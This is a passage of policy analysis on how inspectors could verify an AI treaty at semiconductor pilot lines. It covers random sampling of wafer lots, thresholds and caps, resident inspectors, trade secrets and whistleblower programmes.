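Nobody could examine every wafer on a busy line, but inspectors could choose some at random. Engineers call a batch of 25 wafers a lot, and a line at Albany's published ceiling runs 400 lots a year. Suppose inspectors examine n of N lots, K of the lots are illicit, and the inspectors always recognise an illicit lot when they see one. The chance that they miss all of them is:

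P(miss) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 40 of the 400 lots are illicit and inspectors examine 30, they have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one illicit lot. If only four are illicit, the chance is 27 per cent. The table gives the computing power at stake, assuming Huawei's two-die design, 0.26 flaws per square centimetre and no packaging losses.

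| Illicit lots a year | Possible output, in H100-equivalents | Chance of catching one with 30 inspections | Inspections for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12,500 | 96% | 22 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 55% | 82 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 27% | 175 |

Baker gives a simpler formula, which allows inspectors to pick the same item twice. The two formulas give similar results when inspectors sample a small share of the items, but for four illicit lots the simpler one would require about 229 inspections instead of 175.

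Random inspection is therefore good at catching a line that has mostly switched to production, but likely to miss an occasional production lot. Four lots would still matter because, by the draft treaty's arithmetic, the 1,250 H100-equivalents they yield could complete a forbidden training run in a little over nine days.

An institute that ran four illicit lots every year would have a 27 per cent chance of being caught in the first year and a 79 per cent chance of being caught within five years, though by then it could have made more than 6,000 H100-equivalents. Even the first-year risk might deter a government with a lot to lose.

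Inspectors' ability to recognise an illicit lot matters as much as the number of inspections. If they recognised an illicit lot only half the time, their chance of catching at least one of the 40 would fall from 96 to 79 per cent. If they recognised one in ten, it would fall to 26 per cent, slightly lower than if there were only four illicit lots and they recognised every one they inspected.

Inspectors would find it hard to recognise a wafer lot early in processing, when the wafers had only a few layers. Some research wafers carry several customers' designs side by side, which makes them harder to classify. A tenant's contract might prevent inspectors from seeing a design. An institute might also run a real AI processor as a legitimate test for a chip company. Inspectors would recognise that lot easily but would still have to decide whether its 25 wafers were made for an experiment or for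 delivery.

Inspectors could deal with some of this by marking an unfinished lot and examining it again later. Baker suggests that data centres and chip stores hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them, so that inspectors can check them. The same rule could apply to finished wafers. Baker also recommends inspecting at random times and on short notice. If a lot spends ten weeks on the line, inspectors can be sure of finding it there only if they visit more often than every ten weeks.

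Random sampling also requires a complete list of lots. Inspectors could check the list by comparing its wafer count with the count from instruments on the machines, even though those instruments cannot identify an AI processor.

### Thresholds, caps and resident inspectors

An agreement would have to decide which research lines to put on its register. A threshold in wafers would be hard to set, because any threshold high enough to exempt a busy pilot line would also allow a violation. At the same flaw density, a single lot would yield about 625 of Huawei's chips, or 310 H100-equivalents, which is almost 20 times the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

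A threshold based on tools would work better. States could declare every site that has both a scanner capable of making chips at about 7 nm (EUV or immersion) and most of the other machines needed for a full flow. Most university cleanrooms would fall below this threshold. The number of full-flow wafers a site processes could then determine how often inspectors visit, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes more duties on sites that make more chemicals.

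A cap on full-flow wafers would limit the harm from any diversion that inspectors missed. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, a cap of 2,000 a year would hold output to 25,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 125,000 at Albany's ceiling. But it would obstruct some of the most useful research, because an institute preparing a process for a factory needs long runs of identical full-flow wafers. The parties could allow a higher cap for a particular project, which inspectors could then watch more closely.

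To enforce such a cap, inspectors could count how many layers a scanner printed on each wafer. A wafer with dozens of printed layers is close to a full-flow wafer, whatever the operator calls it. Counting wafer starts would not be enough, because that count includes short-loop wafers and leaves out wafers started at other sites. Counting layers would require the kind of instruments Baker proposes for factories, and sites would have to exchange records for wafers that moved between them.

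Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. EUV machines are the easiest to track. Regular checks would show whether a research site had passed one to a hidden fab, but not what the machine had printed. They would also miss lines that use immersion machines instead.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would control a much wider range of equipment. It would require an Executive Council to approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment by consensus, even within one country. This could stop an institute from quietly handing its etching machines to a factory. But toolmakers often move prototypes in and out of pilot lines, and the council's first members, the United States and China, are rivals that would have to agree on each move. The treaty could exempt short loans, but a hidden fab could then get equipment through such loans.

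Inspectors could stay on site at the largest lines. Scher proposes full-time auditors at organisations that are relatively likely to do forbidden research, and points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector at a pilot line could follow a batch of wafers from start to finish and would learn what a normal month looks like. Other users might complain to the inspector if one project took all the machine time. However, a chip inspector might come from a rival state, unlike the American inspectors, who work for their own government.

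The number of inspections need not be an obstacle. If 30 research lines passed the tool threshold, visiting each every two months would mean 180 inspections a year. According to Baker, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. Some chip inspections would take much longer than others, and Baker warns that costs could rise considerably if inspectors had to interrupt a fab's work. Stopping a research line for a day usually costs less than stopping a factory, though a delay at the wrong step can spoil an experiment.

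### Tenants' trade secrets

Companies that use pilot lines may fear that inspectors will carry their secrets to competitors or foreign governments. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. The problem is worse at a pilot line than at most factories because the operator owes confidentiality to many tenants, whereas a factory usually has one owner who can negotiate with inspectors.

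Much of what tenants want to protect would be of no use to an inspector, including the most valuable details of a process, such as its materials, temperatures and machine settings. To recognise an AI processor on a finished wafer, an inspector would mainly need to see the size of the die and the arrangement of its large blocks. A photograph too coarse to show individual transistors could show both. This method would work less well on an unfinished wafer. A company testing a new processor might also regard even the arrangement of blocks as secret.

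A neutral body could examine and keep the photographs of a pilot line's masks, and tell governments only whether each lot matched its declaration. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) recommend neutral verifiers and data-sharing methods that protect privacy in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, though their concern is whether buyers can trust the hardware they receive, not how many chips are made. They would apply the strictest checks to the most critical chips, which on a research line could mean close checks on large processors and light ones on image sensors.

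Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine chip designs under strong information security. Scher also describes an AI system that would read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. A similar system could help inspectors by comparing wafer images with declared designs. Scher warns that inspectors would have to check that the review was complete and that nobody had manipulated the AI. They would have the same problem with wafer images, because the institute would control the line.

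States have accepted inspections near valuable secrets before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But those governments could choose to risk their own secrets, while the operator of a pilot line would need its tenants' agreement, or a law that overrode their contracts, to admit inspectors. New contracts could include inspection from the start, so the objection should become easier to meet as old contracts expire.

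Defence laboratories are harder to inspect. Barnett warns that states may refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified AI research, and they could refuse access to a military chip line for the same reasons. The draft treaty's halt on AI chip production at unmonitored sites would have little effect on a laboratory that already denied making AI chips.

To affect such a laboratory, the rule would have to stop it from using its most advanced machines or make it move them to a building that inspectors could enter. Harack and colleagues similarly advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Many defence laboratories make chips at old nodes and could easily accept this rule, but a laboratory that needed 7 nm chips for weapons could not.

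### Expertise and undeclared sites

Even if inspectors seal a line's masks in a store, its engineers can still use what they have learned. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking experts who could contribute to secret AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and estimate that there are hundreds to thousands of them. Including pilot-line staff could make the number much higher, since about 3,000 people work at the Albany complex alone. Most of them will never work on anything secret, and many will change jobs for ordinary reasons, so tracking individuals would be intrusive and produce many false alarms. A group departure would be more informative, for example if 30 engineers who had run the same line left within a few months and none of them appeared at a known employer.

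Staff may also be the best source of information about undeclared sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as ways to detect secret uses of AI chips, though they call the effectiveness of each unclear. All three could also apply to fabs. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A hidden fab would need many workers, but a few people might be able to arrange an occasional illicit lot while the rest of the staff took it for a customer's experiment.

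Money and protection might persuade more people to come forward. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that a determined government could prevent employees from contacting inspectors, and recommend regular in-person interviews. These would reach people at declared research sites, some of whom might know where former colleagues had gone.

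Inspectors could also check the chips themselves. Many chips have a permanent electronic identifier, and nacicankaya discusses matching these identifiers with records from the time of manufacture in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. A recently made AI chip with no such record would give inspectors reason to suspect an unreported source, but they would have to find the chip and then work out where it came from.

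Once somebody had named a building, a challenge inspection could settle whether it was used for research or production. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections anywhere in a member state, and the state cannot refuse them, but according to Scher no member has ever used this power. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and must reach its proactive decisions by consensus. Unless the treaty made an exception, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.
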